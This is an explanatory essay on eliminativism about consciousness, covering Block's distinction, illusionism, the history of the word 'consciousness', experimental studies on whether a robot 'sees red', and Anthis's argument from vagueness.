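# Eliminativism about Consciousness: Does the Word Name Anything, and Should We Stop Using It?

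## What does it mean to be an eliminativist about consciousness?

Eliminativism about consciousness covers two positions in the philosophy of mind. Some eliminativists hold that consciousness, as most people conceive of it, does not exist. Others hold that scientists should stop using the concept because it is too vague or muddled to be useful, though they may accept that consciousness exists. Both are minority views, and the first has drawn unusually harsh criticism. *Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak 2018) reports that Galen Strawson called eliminativists crazy "in a distinctively philosophical way" and that John Searle doubted any sane person could deny that feelings exist. These criticisms apply to people who deny feelings, not to those who merely think "consciousness" is a bad scientific term.

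### Denying the thing and dropping the word

Irvine and Sprevak use the name entity eliminativism for the claim that something does not exist, and discourse eliminativism for the claim that science should stop talking and thinking in terms of it. Both views can be held about things other than consciousness. Practically everyone today is an entity eliminativist about Zeus, and about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Discourse eliminativism concerns only serious science, so a discourse eliminativist about consciousness doesn't object to talk of it in novels or jokes.

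The two claims need different arguments. To show that a thing does not exist, an eliminativist has to agree with her opponents about what it would be like if it did, because otherwise they are only using a word differently. Then she has to argue that nothing fits that description. The case against a concept is more practical. The critic tries to show that the concept harms research, perhaps by lumping together things that have little in common or by producing disagreements that no evidence could settle. She also has to offer something better, since scientists seldom give up a way of working without a replacement.

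One can hold either view and reject the other. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that atoms did not exist, but he wanted physicists to keep talking about them because the talk helped them remember and predict results. Mach was wrong about atoms, but his position was coherent. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, by contrast, wanted psychology to explain behaviour without appeal to inner states, including conscious ones. His objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist" but that they were irrelevant to the kind of explanation he wanted.

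Skinner's combination is reasonable for some everyday words, though it can look like a dodge. William Ramsey gives the example of weeds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*. Botanists have no use for the category, because what counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants and the word doesn't match the natural groupings of plants. It would still be silly to say that there are no weeds.

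Ramsey, though, uses the example of weeds to object to the name "discourse eliminativism". He thinks that people who accept the existence of a thing are not eliminativists about it in any proper sense, so the name invites confusion. It also covers too many cases, such as doctors replacing the word "consumption" with "tuberculosis" while still believing in the disease. He would prefer a phrase like "category dissolution". In *Method Before Ontology*, Tümkaya (2026) replies that Ramsey has the history backwards. On his reading, the philosophers who founded the tradition, among them W. V. O. Quine, Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty, cared first about how to revise, replace or retire psychological notions under pressure from science, and drew their conclusions about what exists from that. If so, a proposal to retire "consciousness" from research is eliminativist in the original sense.

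Ramsey seems right that the word "eliminativist" on its own misleads, since most people will take it to mean denying that consciousness exists. Saying each time whether the target is consciousness itself or talk about it prevents most of the confusion, whichever of them is right about the founders.

### What the word covers

Anyone who asks whether consciousness exists has to say what they mean by the word, which is harder than it looks. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" because the one word covers several quite different things. He compares it to Aristotle's use of "velocity", which sometimes meant average speed over a journey and sometimes speed at an instant, and which led to bad reasoning. Block separated two kinds of consciousness, and most of the later debate uses his terms.

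A mental state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Someone who notices that the milk has run out can say so, put milk on the shopping list and conclude that breakfast will be toast. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states too.

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as the taste of a strawberry as one bites into it. Block admits that he cannot define it without going in a circle, and thinks he can only offer rough synonyms and point to examples. The best-known synonym comes from Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which proposed that a creature has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. Nagel assumed that there is something it is like for a bat to find its way by sonar, even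 though no human being can imagine what it is like.

The phrase "what it is like" can mislead because it is sometimes used to ask for a comparison. If a child asks what a lychee is like, we can answer "a bit like a grape". Nagel instead used the phrase to mean "how it is for the subject himself". In that sense, what it is like to step into a cold shower is how the cold feels to the person under it.

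Philosophers also speak of qualia (singular: quale), the felt qualities that experiences are said to have, such as the painfulness of a toothache. Some writers add further features to the definition, such as being private or impossible to describe, and much of the dispute over qualia is about whether those features belong there.

Phenomenal and access consciousness normally occur together, but philosophers dispute whether one can occur without the other. Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On his account, the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access conscious of it only at noon. A critic could say that the person had no experience of the noise until noon, or had some access to it all along. Irvine and Sprevak report that Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett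 find it implausible to call a state conscious if neither the subject nor any scientist can access it.

Block has to imagine the opposite case, access without feeling. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say that they see nothing in one region of their visual field, yet guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Neurologists call this blindsight. Block takes these patients at their word that they see nothing, but he thinks that they lack access as well, because they can use the information only when an experimenter asks them to choose. He therefore invents a "superblindsighter", who can prompt himself and simply finds that he knows there is a line there, without any experience of seeing it. Block says that he does not know whether there are any actual cases of access without feeling.

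Eliminativists who deny that consciousness exists are denying phenomenal consciousness. Nobody in this debate doubts that people can report what they see and act on it. Discourse eliminativists sometimes target more than phenomenal consciousness. Elizabeth Irvine has argued that the general concept of consciousness, including access consciousness, does not pick out a category that scientists can use.

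### Physicalism and the hard problem

Realism about phenomenal consciousness is the view that it exists, whatever its nature turns out to be. Much of the motive for denying that consciousness exists is a worry about how it could fit into a physical world.

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical or made up of the physical. A physicalist can believe in things that physics textbooks don't mention, such as traffic jams, because a traffic jam is nothing more than vehicles, drivers and a road in a certain arrangement. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, uses "physical" in this broad sense, for any property that is either microphysical or realised in microphysical properties. A physicalist about the mind expects pains and tastes, if they are real, to be related to the brain roughly as a traffic jam is related to the cars.

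The hard problem is to explain why physical processes are accompanied by felt experience at all. David Chalmers set it out in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), where he contrasted it with what he called the easy problems. When someone touches a hot pan, the easy problems are to explain how nerves carry the signal, how the hand jerks back, how the person remembers to use a cloth next time and how they come to say "that hurt". These are easy in the sense that scientists know what kind of mechanism would explain them, though Chalmers thought that getting the details right might take a century or two. The hard problem is why all this activity comes with a feeling of pain, when one might have expected it to go on without any feeling.

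### Where the positions lie

Frankish lays out the main answers with an analogy. Suppose someone appears to move objects by thought alone. One could accept that the power is real and revise physics to explain it. One could also accept that it is real but look for a known force behind it, such as electromagnetism. Or one could conclude that it is a trick and ask how the trick works.

Applied to phenomenal consciousness, these responses give radical realism, conservative realism and illusionism. Radical realists include dualists, who hold that experience is something beyond the physical, and some who suspect that humans will never understand experience. Illusionists are entity eliminativists because they hold that experiences seem to have felt qualities but do not have them. Someone who criticizes the concept of phenomenal consciousness need not accept any of the three positions, so the table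 lists that view in a separate row.

| Position | Does phenomenal consciousness exist? | What needs explaining | What should happen to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical realism | Yes, and present science cannot account for it | How experience fits into nature, perhaps through new basic laws or properties | Keep it |
| Conservative realism | Yes, and it is physical | How processes in the brain give rise to felt experience, using ordinary science | Keep it, perhaps with corrections |
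| Illusionism | No | Why experience seems to have felt qualities | Keep it in daily life; illusionists may differ about science |
| Discourse eliminativism | Yes, no or undecided, depending on the person | The particular capacities and measurements that the word runs together | Drop it from science |

The distinction readers most often miss is the one between conservative realism and illusionism, because both hold that only the physical exists. Quine doubted that explaining a mental state as a bodily state really differs from eliminating it in favour of the bodily state. The usual reply contrasts two historical cases, both of which Ramsey discusses. When physicists found that light is electromagnetic radiation, nobody concluded that light doesn't exist. But when doctors found out what schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome are, people concluded that there are no demons, because nothing in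 the new account was enough like a demon to be called one. A conservative realist expects felt experience to be explained as light was, while an illusionist expects that at least the felt qualities will turn out, like demons, not to exist.

How much of consciousness survives eliminativism depends partly on what the word "consciousness" has to mean, which is why illusionists resent being told that they deny consciousness. Frankish's *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024) describes pain in the functional sense as a complicated reaction to harm, with effects on the body, thought and behaviour. Frankish accepts that this reaction is real but denies that pain is also an inner awfulness distinct from all those reactions. Strawson objects that this keeps the word but changes its meaning. Katalin Balog's reply, *Illusionism's discontent*, describes Frankish's position as "conservative eliminativism",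 which is accurate enough as long as "eliminativism" is taken to refer to phenomenal consciousness.

Illusionists do not have to be discourse eliminativists either. Frankish thinks scientists might be wise to stop talking about phenomenal properties, to avoid confusion. Irvine and Sprevak expect such talk to continue. They point out that a psychologist who studies children's dreams will need to mention Santa Claus, and nobody will think she believes in him.

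### Beliefs are not feelings

Readers who already know eliminativism probably know it as eliminative materialism, the view associated with Paul and Patricia Churchland. Its main target was propositional attitudes rather than consciousness. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that it will rain or hoping that it will stop, whose content a whole sentence can express. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argued that the common-sense conception of the mind is a "radically false theory".

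The argument starts from the idea that people explain one another with a rough theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. One of its rules is that people tend to do what they believe is the best way to get what they want. The theory posits beliefs and desires, much as an older theory posited demons. The Churchlands argued that folk psychology is a bad theory because it does not explain why people dream or how memory works, it has hardly developed, and folk theories of physics and disease turned out to be badly wrong. Patricia Churchland added that beliefs seem to have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, but inside the brain we find firing rates and spreading activation. Critics answered that an incomplete theory need not be false, and that the brain's wiring may be the wrong level at which to look for beliefs, just as a computer's circuits are the wrong place to look for its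 program.

Very little of this bears on feelings. A toothache does not seem to be structured like a sentence, so the failure to find sentences in the brain is no evidence against toothaches. The Churchlands themselves expected felt qualities to turn out to be brain states, which makes them conservative realists about feelings. Dennett held nearly the reverse view. He denied that there are qualia but was content to keep describing people as having beliefs. Eliminativism about beliefs and eliminativism about feelings are not entirely separate, because some philosophers treat pain as one more posit of folk psychology, and Georges Rey has argued since the 1980s that consciousness itself may correspond to nothing real.

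The standard objections differ as well. Critics of the denial of beliefs say that nobody can sincerely assert the view without believing it. C. D. Broad made a related point in 1925, when he observed that a mistaken judgement is itself a mental state. Illusionists can dismiss this objection because illusionism doesn't deny beliefs, so they can believe it. In fact, they rely on beliefs, or something close to them, because they explain why people are so sure that they have qualia by saying that people falsely judge that they do. Someone who denied both beliefs and feelings would need another account of what the mistake is.

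## Where does the concept come from, and does everyone have it?

English had no word "consciousness" before the seventeenth century, and philosophers began regularly using the term "phenomenal consciousness" only in the 1990s. This history matters to eliminativists because many realists say that everyone knows from their own case what consciousness is. If so, we would expect people in most times and places to have had some way of talking about it.

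### From shared knowledge to felt experience

The Latin verb *conscio* joins the words for "with" and "know", and the Greek *sunoida* has the same structure. The Oxford philosopher P. M. S. Hacker, in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, explains that both verbs meant knowing something together with another person, or being privy to it. "Conscious" had the same meaning when it entered English at the start of the seventeenth century. Someone who was "conscious to" a crime was in on it. In 1625 Francis Bacon applied the word to a person's private knowledge of his own faults, though Thomas Hobbes still used it in *Leviathan* (1651) for two or more people who know the same fact. "Conscious to" slowly gave way to "conscious of".

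Neither use had much to do with feelings. People could be conscious of things outside the mind, such as the lateness of the hour or a neighbour's virtues. Hacker thinks that philosophers narrowed the word to the contents of one's own mind, and that Descartes started this almost by accident. Descartes used the Latin word once in the *Meditations* (1641), and he worked out the view that we have direct and infallible knowledge of whatever is passing in our minds only after critics objected to that remark. The historian of philosophy Miira Tuominen, in *Problems with 'consciousness'*, credits Ralph Cudworth with bringing the noun into English philosophy in 1678, when it still had no clear definition. The most influential account was John Locke's, published about a decade later. He called consciousness "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind", as if we had an inner sense for noticing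 our thoughts.

On Locke's account, people are conscious of their thoughts. Philosophers today more often ask what makes a thought or a pain itself conscious, and *Why ‘consciousness’ means what it does* traces how that question became possible. Seventeenth-century writers called people conscious and, poetically, objects (Aphra Behn wrote of "conscious curtains" around a lovers' bed), but they did not call mental states conscious. In the late nineteenth century, psychologists began to propose mental states that people could not know about directly in themselves. They then needed a word for the remaining states, and came to call them "conscious".

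The felt side of experience became central even later. Hacker traces the revival of interest to the 1970s, and above all to Nagel's essay on bats, which tied consciousness to there being something it is like to have an experience. Block's label "phenomenal consciousness" followed two decades later.

Hacker thinks that this last notion is nonsense, and his main argument is about grammar. If someone asks a teenager what it was like to win at Wimbledon, a good answer is "It was overwhelming", not "It was like overwhelming". So we may conclude that there was something that it was to win, namely overwhelming, but not something it was *like* to win. Hacker adds that most experiences have no such character. Seeing the buttons on a shirt, or hearing someone say "and", is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

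The point about grammar seems weak. Philosophers can adopt an odd phrase as a technical term, as physicists did with the "spin" of an electron, so long as readers understand what it stands for. The remark about buttons is more interesting. Hacker treats the felt character of an experience as a matter of whether the person likes it. A realist will answer that seeing a white button feels different from seeing a black one, even to someone who doesn't care about either. Hacker replies that white and black are qualities of the buttons, not of the seeing. Whoever is right, his reading of the everyday question "What was it like?" resembles what experimenters have found about ordinary people in the robot studies discussed below.

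### Wilkes's argument from other languages

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes based an argument on this kind of history in *"—", yishi, duh, um in zavest* (the Slovenian version of a 1988 paper). The dash in the title stands for a Greek word she could not find.

Wilkes starts from the claim, made by defenders of consciousness, that we all obviously know we are conscious and the only difficulty is to describe and explain it. If so, consciousness should be more like a tiger than an electron. Ordinary people noticed tigers before zoologists explained them, whereas nobody had noticed electrons before physicists proposed them. It is therefore more surprising to find cultures that had no word for consciousness, supposedly obvious to everyone and present in every waking moment, than to find a culture with no word for electrons.

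Wilkes's main example is classical Greek, which had nothing that even roughly matched "mind" or "consciousness". The usual candidate for "mind" is *psyche*, but having a psyche just meant being alive, so grass had one. The Greeks were nonetheless interested in psychology. Aristotle wrote about sleep, dreams, the five senses, pain, emotion and reasoning, which make up most of what we would now call conscious life. He noted that we usually perceive that we are perceiving, but he said in the same passage that we perceive that we are walking, so he does not seem to have thought that the mind has a special kind of access to itself. Some modern commentators complain that he neglected consciousness. Wilkes replies that they should first say, with examples, what he left out.

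For Chinese she relied on native speakers, chiefly the philosopher Qiu Renzong. The nearest word is *yishi*, whose two parts originally meant knowing and remembering. Qiu found three modern uses. In one, *yishi* is the opposite of matter and includes even will and personality, which is far too broad. In another, it applies only to the highest level of mental development, which depends on language, so it excludes animal pain. In the third, it means being aware of something, which matches only one English use of "conscious".

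The evidence from earlier English is weaker than Wilkes suggests. She grants that "conscience" and the Middle English "inwit" overlapped with "consciousness", and Hacker points out that "aware of" is much older than "conscious of". A Tudor farmer could therefore have said that he was aware of a pain, though he had no noun for the whole realm of such awareness. English speakers also didn't have the word "unconscious" until 1751. Wilkes suggests that they hadn't needed it, because before Descartes everyone took it for granted that people are unaware of much of their own minds.

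Croatian does not belong on the list, though it sometimes appears there. Tim Bayne (2026), in *What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?*, reports that Wilkes found no Croatian synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". In fact she says that *svijest* does perfectly well for "consciousness", and that "mind" has no exact match because *um* is too intellectual and *duh* too spiritual. She uses the example to show that psychologists can do without a word that English speakers think they need. Croatian psychologists worked without settling which of the two words meant "mind", and she suspects that English-speaking psychologists could do without "consciousness" just as easily.

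Wilkes says that facts about vocabulary prove nothing and should only arouse suspicion. Her other argument is that "conscious" does not name a natural kind, a grouping that follows a real division in nature and so supports prediction. She doesn't require all conscious phenomena to obey exactly the same laws. "Metal" is a respectable scientific category although different metals behave differently, because some informative laws hold for all of them. Words with "g" as their fourth letter don't form such a category, because they have nothing else in common.

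She then sorts what people call conscious into four groups, each with unclear cases:

- Being awake as opposed to asleep. It is unclear what to say about people who are dreaming, hypnotised or having an epileptic seizure.
- Bodily sensations such as pain and itching. These shade into slight pressures that we never notice but that make us shift position, even in our sleep. People who cannot feel pain also fail to make these small adjustments, which suggests to Wilkes that a scientist might class the unnoticed pressures with pains.
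- Seeing, hearing and the other senses. Wilkes describes a driver who brakes for a lorry while deep in conversation and remembers nothing of it. When she raised the case at a conference, the psychologists there split about evenly over whether the driver had been conscious.
- Thoughts, beliefs and wishes. Some go through our heads in words, like "I'm out of toothpaste". Others we attribute to people from what they do, as when someone stumbles and we say he thought there was another step.

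Wilkes doubts that any informative law holds for both a toothache and a thought about mathematics simply because both are conscious. A defender of phenomenal consciousness can fairly reply that Wilkes has mixed together several meanings of an everyday word, which Block's later distinctions separate. But if philosophers had to carefully extract the idea of phenomenal consciousness from the everyday word, it is harder to maintain that everybody had it all along.

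### What a missing word can show

Bayne gives another example from Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile. Its speakers use the word *rakizuam* for some of what "consciousness" means, but the word also includes an awareness of how one depends on other people and on the natural world. Bayne wonders what debates about other minds would have looked like if Mapudungun had become the language of science. He asks whether the concept of consciousness needs to be central to the study of minds, or belongs in science at all, but concedes that the example settles nothing. The languages on Wilkes's list also had no words for quarks or for apoptosis, the programmed death of cells, though both exist.

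Wilkes anticipated this objection, which is why she contrasts tigers with electrons. Comparing consciousness to quarks protects its existence, but only by treating it as something people might fail to notice until a theory draws their attention to it. Realists who say we know consciousness better than anything else can't be comfortable with that. They could say instead that people often have no word for what is always present, since we name things to tell them apart. This has some merit, but people fall into dreamless sleep and wake up again, so they could have contrasted consciousness with its absence.

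A language can lack a general word while having plenty of words for the things that fall under it. A people with no word for furniture may still own chairs and beds. The ancient Greeks had words for pain, and Aristotle wrote about it, but they seem to have lacked a category that groups the painfulness of a toothache with the look of red and separates both from digestion and walking.

Even this is not certain, because the Greek texts are hard to interpret. The most promising word is *sunaisthêsis*, which some translators render as "consciousness". Tuominen quotes the Stoic philosopher Hierocles, who used it around 200 CE for an animal's awareness of its own body. He observed that bulls fight with their horns because they perceive that they have them and what they are for. Tuominen translates the word as "awareness", because Hierocles may have meant only that a bull has and uses information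 about its horns, and nothing about what that feels like. In Block's terms, the passage could be about access consciousness alone.

Some scholars have concluded from such evidence that ancient philosophers were eliminativists. Tuominen thinks that both this conclusion and the claim that the ancients cared about nothing similar go too far. She takes the evidence to suggest only that they did not formulate the hard problem. Carpenter (2007), in *On Plato's lack of consciousness*, proposes that Greek may have had no word for consciousness because the concept would have had no use in the way Greek philosophers thought about the mind. If Carpenter is right, the Greeks neither overlooked nor denied anything.

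### Does a robot see red?

Living people can answer questions, so whether they have the category is open to experiment. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, which came out in a journal in 2010, reasoned that if people know phenomenal consciousness from their own case, they should class seeing red with feeling pain, as philosophers do. They tested this on 603 people, 372 of whom had studied philosophy at university. Each participant read about either a normal student called Timmy or a simple robot called Jimmy, which had a video camera, wheels and grasping arms. The character either moved a red box, picking it out from boxes of other colours, or received an electric shock. Participants then rated whether he saw red, or whether he felt pain, on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. These were the average answers:

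| | Human saw red | Human felt pain | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 6.44 | 3.48 | 2.02 |
| Other people | 5.98 | 6.15 | 5.15 | 2.54 |

Philosophers tended to deny that the robot felt pain or saw red. Other people also denied that it felt pain, but they mostly agreed that it saw red.

A later experiment with smells gave a hint about how non-philosophers were classifying these states. They tended to agree that the robot had smelled isoamyl acetate, a chemical unfamiliar to most people (average 5.31), but were neutral about whether it had smelled banana (4.11) or vomit (4.15). Isoamyl acetate smells of banana, so the difference presumably came from familiar associations. Sytsma and Machery proposed that ordinary people think of subjective experience in terms of valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. This is close to how Hacker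 interpreted the question "What was it like?" Sytsma now doubts the valence proposal and thinks that people regard colours and pains as qualities in the world or the body, not in the mind.

The standard objection is that "see" is ambiguous. When we say that a supermarket door "sees" us coming, we mean only that it detects us. Perhaps people who said that the robot saw red meant only that it detected red. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested this by letting participants choose as many descriptions as they liked from a list that included "detected green" and "saw green". Given these options, only 7 out of 25 people chose "saw green" for the robot, compared with 16 out of 28 for the human.

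Sytsma replies in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that something must have been wrong with the list, because barely half the participants agreed that a normal human being had seen or detected the colour. He repeated the study with 90 people, and 42 per cent now said the robot saw blue. When he changed the wording to "saw the blue box" and asked 100 more, slightly over half agreed.

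These corrections show that the original result was not a fluke, but they don't resolve the ambiguity. Sytsma himself suspects that participants take "see" and "detect" to mean much the same here. If so, someone who says the robot saw the box is neither crediting it with felt experience nor denying that human seeing has a felt side. The experiment would then show only that the everyday word "see" lacks the philosophers' meaning, not that ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept.

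Evidence that doesn't depend on the word "see" points in the same direction as the robot studies. Sytsma and Fischer (2023) studied how people use "experience", the most likely everyday name for phenomenal consciousness, in large collections of text. Outside universities, the word mostly refers to knowledge, as in "ten years' experience", or to public events. Only in the philosophy of mind does it mostly refer to mental states. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the robot study across cultures and again found that people were more willing to say that a robot sees colours than that it feels pain. However, Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, concluded that ordinary people do have a notion of felt qualities, but think of the qualities as physical.

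This evidence counts moderately against the claim that any attentive person already has the concept of phenomenal consciousness, but not against the existence of pains. A realist can retreat to saying that particular feelings are obvious but that people need teaching to see what those feelings have in common, as children need teaching to see that whales and mice are both mammals. This seems reasonable, but it makes the category part of a theory, and people can be wrong about theories. Realists have often said that people cannot be wrong about consciousness in that way.

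### Do ordinary people find a hard problem?

People might have the concept and still see nothing puzzling about consciousness. Rodrigo Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, assumed that people understand phenomenal consciousness and asked whether they think brain processes leave it unexplained. In the first of four online studies, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain is throbbing or stabbing. They also read a similar text about water and H2O. For pain, 81 per cent agreed that the brain activity fully explains its properties, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain is just that activity. Average agreement was about as strong for water. A second study with 64 people gave similar percentages for pain, even among those who had read no scientific background,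 though agreement was somewhat higher for water.

Díaz then tried to make the puzzle clearer by telling sixty new participants that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that people have debated the relation between them for centuries. Agreement fell to 47 per cent for explanation and 57 per cent for identity. Many of those who disagreed said that brain science was still at an early stage, and only about a quarter of all participants gave reasons suggesting that pain is something more than brain activity. In the last study, with 119 people, 41 per cent leaned towards finding a problem and 48 per cent leaned against. Participants who thought the science was good or complete were less likely to find one. Being reflective, or attentive to one's own feelings, made no significant difference. This bears on Chalmers's expectation that most people will find consciousness puzzling,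 at least if they are reflective members of contemporary Western cultures.

Díaz concludes that few people find a hard problem, that those who do are mostly reacting to unfinished science, and that there is probably no hard problem. The data don't justify the last conclusion. Participants may have taken "fully explains" to mean that the brain activity always produces the pain, which a dualist could accept. Those who already doubted that pain is physical may have rated the science as poor for that reason. Díaz checked for this with a questionnaire about inward attention, but its items, such as whether examining one's feelings helps with personal problems, do not obviously measure how well someone knows what pain feels like.

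A more recent survey also gives less support to the idea that ordinary people readily accept physicalism. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) asked people the same questions about consciousness and digestion, such as whether each consists of something physical. Participants generally treated digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed. The results may differ from those of Díaz's first studies because "consciousness" makes people think of the self or the soul, whereas "pain" makes them think of the body. Wording clearly matters a great deal, since Díaz cut agreement from about four in five to about half by adding only a paragraph about an old debate.

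## Is the concept too vague for "is it conscious?" to have an answer?

If the word "consciousness" has a tangled history and people disagree about what it covers, a question such as "Is a honeybee conscious?" may have no answer. Most people who ask it assume it has one, even if nobody ever finds it. Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, argues that they are wrong and concludes that consciousness, as they conceive of it, does not exist. Anthis thinks the debate has stalled because each side relies on its own intuitions about whether experience needs a special kind of explanation. He hoped to make progress with an argument about what words mean.

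### From imprecise words to a missing property

The argument has six steps:

1. People define consciousness with phrases such as "what it is like to be" something, and they use the word in questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?"
2. The definitions are imprecise.
3. The questions imply precision, because people ask them as if each had a correct answer.
4. So the way people define the word is inconsistent with the way they use it.
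5. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could sort things by whether, and to what extent, they have it.
6. Nobody could sort things by an imprecisely defined property, so consciousness does not exist.

To show that the definitions are imprecise, Anthis imagines that engineers have built a sophisticated AI system and understand every detail of how it works. They want to know whether it is conscious, but they can't work out what to check for from the phrase "something it is like". The same problem arises within a single mind. Most people would find it hard to say whether they consciously experience their vestibular sense, which keeps track of which way up the body is.

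The questions do seem to imply precision. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, points out that nobody expects research to discover how few hairs a man must have to count as bald, but people do expect it to discover whether octopuses have feelings.

The premise about existence allows a property to exist even if humans cannot detect it. Anthis accepts that there may be a blue moon in the Andromeda galaxy right now, although its light would take millions of years to reach us. His argument also differs from the familiar worry that we cannot know what others feel, because he allows his imaginary judge to see into every mind. He thinks that even this judge could not answer the question, because it is too vague for the judge to know what to look for.

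Anthis illustrates this with an invented word. Someone draws circles, triangles and squiggles on a sheet of paper, points to one and says, "That is a baltad." Nobody can say which other shapes are baltads. More examples would not help, because the speaker has no definition in mind. Anthis says that baltadness does not exist, even though we know that one baltad does.

He treats consciousness in the same way. Anthis grants that when a woman attends to her own toothache and says "this", she refers to something that exists, which he calls consciousness-as-self-reference. He denies that consciousness-as-property exists, meaning a feature that she shares with some other beings and that any given being either has or lacks. He therefore thinks Strawson is mocking eliminativists for a position that nobody holds.

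The comparison with baltads is weaker than the argument needs. The speaker picked the shape for no reason, so it has nothing special in common with any other shape. A toothache, the look of red and a feeling of joy do seem to have something in common, and most realists think pointing to such examples is enough to give "consciousness" its meaning. Anthis replies that the examples all come from one person and don't tell her how to apply the word to bees.

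### Baldness and mountains

The argument depends mostly on its premise about existence, which requires a property to sort everything. This is very demanding, since it implies that there are no mountains and no bald men. Anthis asks whether Mount Davidson in San Francisco, at 282 metres, is a mountain. A judge who knew everything about its rocks and slopes could not say, because the word "mountain" has no exact lower limit. The same is true of the word "bald" and a man with thinning hair.

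Anthis accepts this. He says that wetness and brightness don't exist in his sense either, though they do exist in the everyday sense, as loose clusters of similar things. The everyday sense causes no trouble because people don't do research to find out whether a raincoat is wet. They know that the answer depends on how they choose to use the word. He would not object if they talked about consciousness the same way.

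Anthis offers two versions of the premise and says that his argument works with both. The strict version requires the judge to be able to sort all things, and the lenient version only the vast majority. But baldness seems to pass the lenient test. Nearly everything in the universe is clearly not a bald man, most bald men are clearly bald, and for the rest the judge could report the extent of the baldness by counting hairs. Almost nothing passes the strict test. In a footnote, he wonders whether even "gold" is perfectly precise, since physicists might one day find an atom just like a gold atom but with an extra, unknown particle.

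So vagueness alone doesn't establish his conclusion. Under the lenient test, he has to claim that "conscious" is like "baltad" and gives no guidance at all beyond one's own case. Under the strict test, he can say that consciousness doesn't exist, but only in the sense that mountains don't exist either.

He comes close to admitting this. He says readers who dislike his definition of existence may take his question to be whether consciousness is vaguer than we make it out to be. He thinks "Consciousness exists, but qualia do not" might express the same view of the world as his, and he recommends keeping the word "consciousness" for now. His argument therefore supports a conclusion about how we ask whether something is conscious. People who ask whether a bee is conscious combine two questions: what the bee's mind can do, which needs research, and which of those abilities we want to count as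 consciousness, which doesn't.

A realist will say that this leaves out her question, which is whether there is anything it is like to be the bee. She thinks that a judge who knew everything would know that too, and could sort all creatures by it. Anthis concedes that his argument then depends on whether we trust the intuition that consciousness exists. He argues that we shouldn't, because our ancestors got no feedback on such questions, so evolution had no chance to make us good at them, and because we like to think that we are special. He also repeats a story in which Wittgenstein asked why people used to find it natural to think that the sun goes round the earth. Elizabeth Anscombe supposed it was because it looked that way, and Wittgenstein asked what it would have looked like if it had looked as if the earth were turning. Anthis thinks, similarly, that things would seem just as they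 do now if there were no property of consciousness. These points are reasonable, but they are arguments about intuitions, which he had hoped to avoid.

### Four cases and three definitions

An example shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Take four candidates:

- an adult who is awake and has a headache
- a honeybee looking for food
- a patient under light anaesthesia, who squeezes a nurse's hand when asked to but cannot speak and is laying down no memories
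- a computer program that describes pictures in fluent sentences but learns nothing new while in use

Three possible definitions of "conscious" are much more precise than "something it is like". On the first, a thing is conscious if it has a working brain. On the second, it is conscious if it can, at that moment, learn flexibly, for instance by linking a new smell with food and dropping the link when the food stops coming. On the third, it is conscious if it can put into words what it is taking in. None is a good theory of consciousness, but serious theories do appeal to flexible learning or to the ability to report.

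| | Has a working brain | Can learn flexibly now | Can say what it is taking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a headache | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lightly anaesthetised patient | Yes | No | No |
| Computer program | No | No | Yes |

On every definition, the adult is conscious and a pebble is not. Whether the bee, the patient and the program are conscious depends on the definition, even though the facts about them stay the same. Anyone who wants to know whether the bee is *really* conscious would have to say what further fact she has in mind, and Anthis thinks there isn't one. On his view, it makes no sense even to give the program a 10 per cent chance of being conscious until somebody has said what would count as being conscious.

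Research still matters, because once a definition is in place, the facts decide whether something is conscious. Anthis would replace "consciousness" with a list of features that includes learning from reward, pursuing goals and having moods. He cites a 2011 experiment in which agitated honeybees behaved more pessimistically, which suggests that they have something like moods. He also describes a discovery that would make the vagueness almost harmless. Suppose scientists switched off a brain circuit and people said that everything was the same except that it no longer felt like anything to be them. Suppose too that AI systems reported feelings if and only if engineers gave them the same circuit. Everyone might then agree to define consciousness by that circuit. Anthis considers this extremely unlikely.

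His claim that even a judge with unlimited knowledge could not classify anyone as conscious except, perhaps, the judge himself is stronger than the example supports. The adult is conscious on all three definitions, and would be on nearly any other that people might seriously propose. Some philosophers of language hold that a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. For example, a man with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line. Likewise, doubts about bees give us no reason to doubt that a person with a headache is conscious.

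This does not prove that the adult has felt experience. All three definitions are about what a thing contains or can do, and a realist will say that none of them mentions feeling. David Chalmers wrote in 1996 that whether a mouse or a virus has conscious experience is not a matter for stipulation. Chin disagrees. Biologists divide animals into species in several overlapping ways, and different groups legitimately settle on different ones for different purposes. Chin thinks scientists who study consciousness could do the same, provided the evidence limits their choices. That seems sensible if the word is loose in the way "species" is. Chalmers thinks it is not, because he thinks there is a definite fact about the mouse, whatever we decide.

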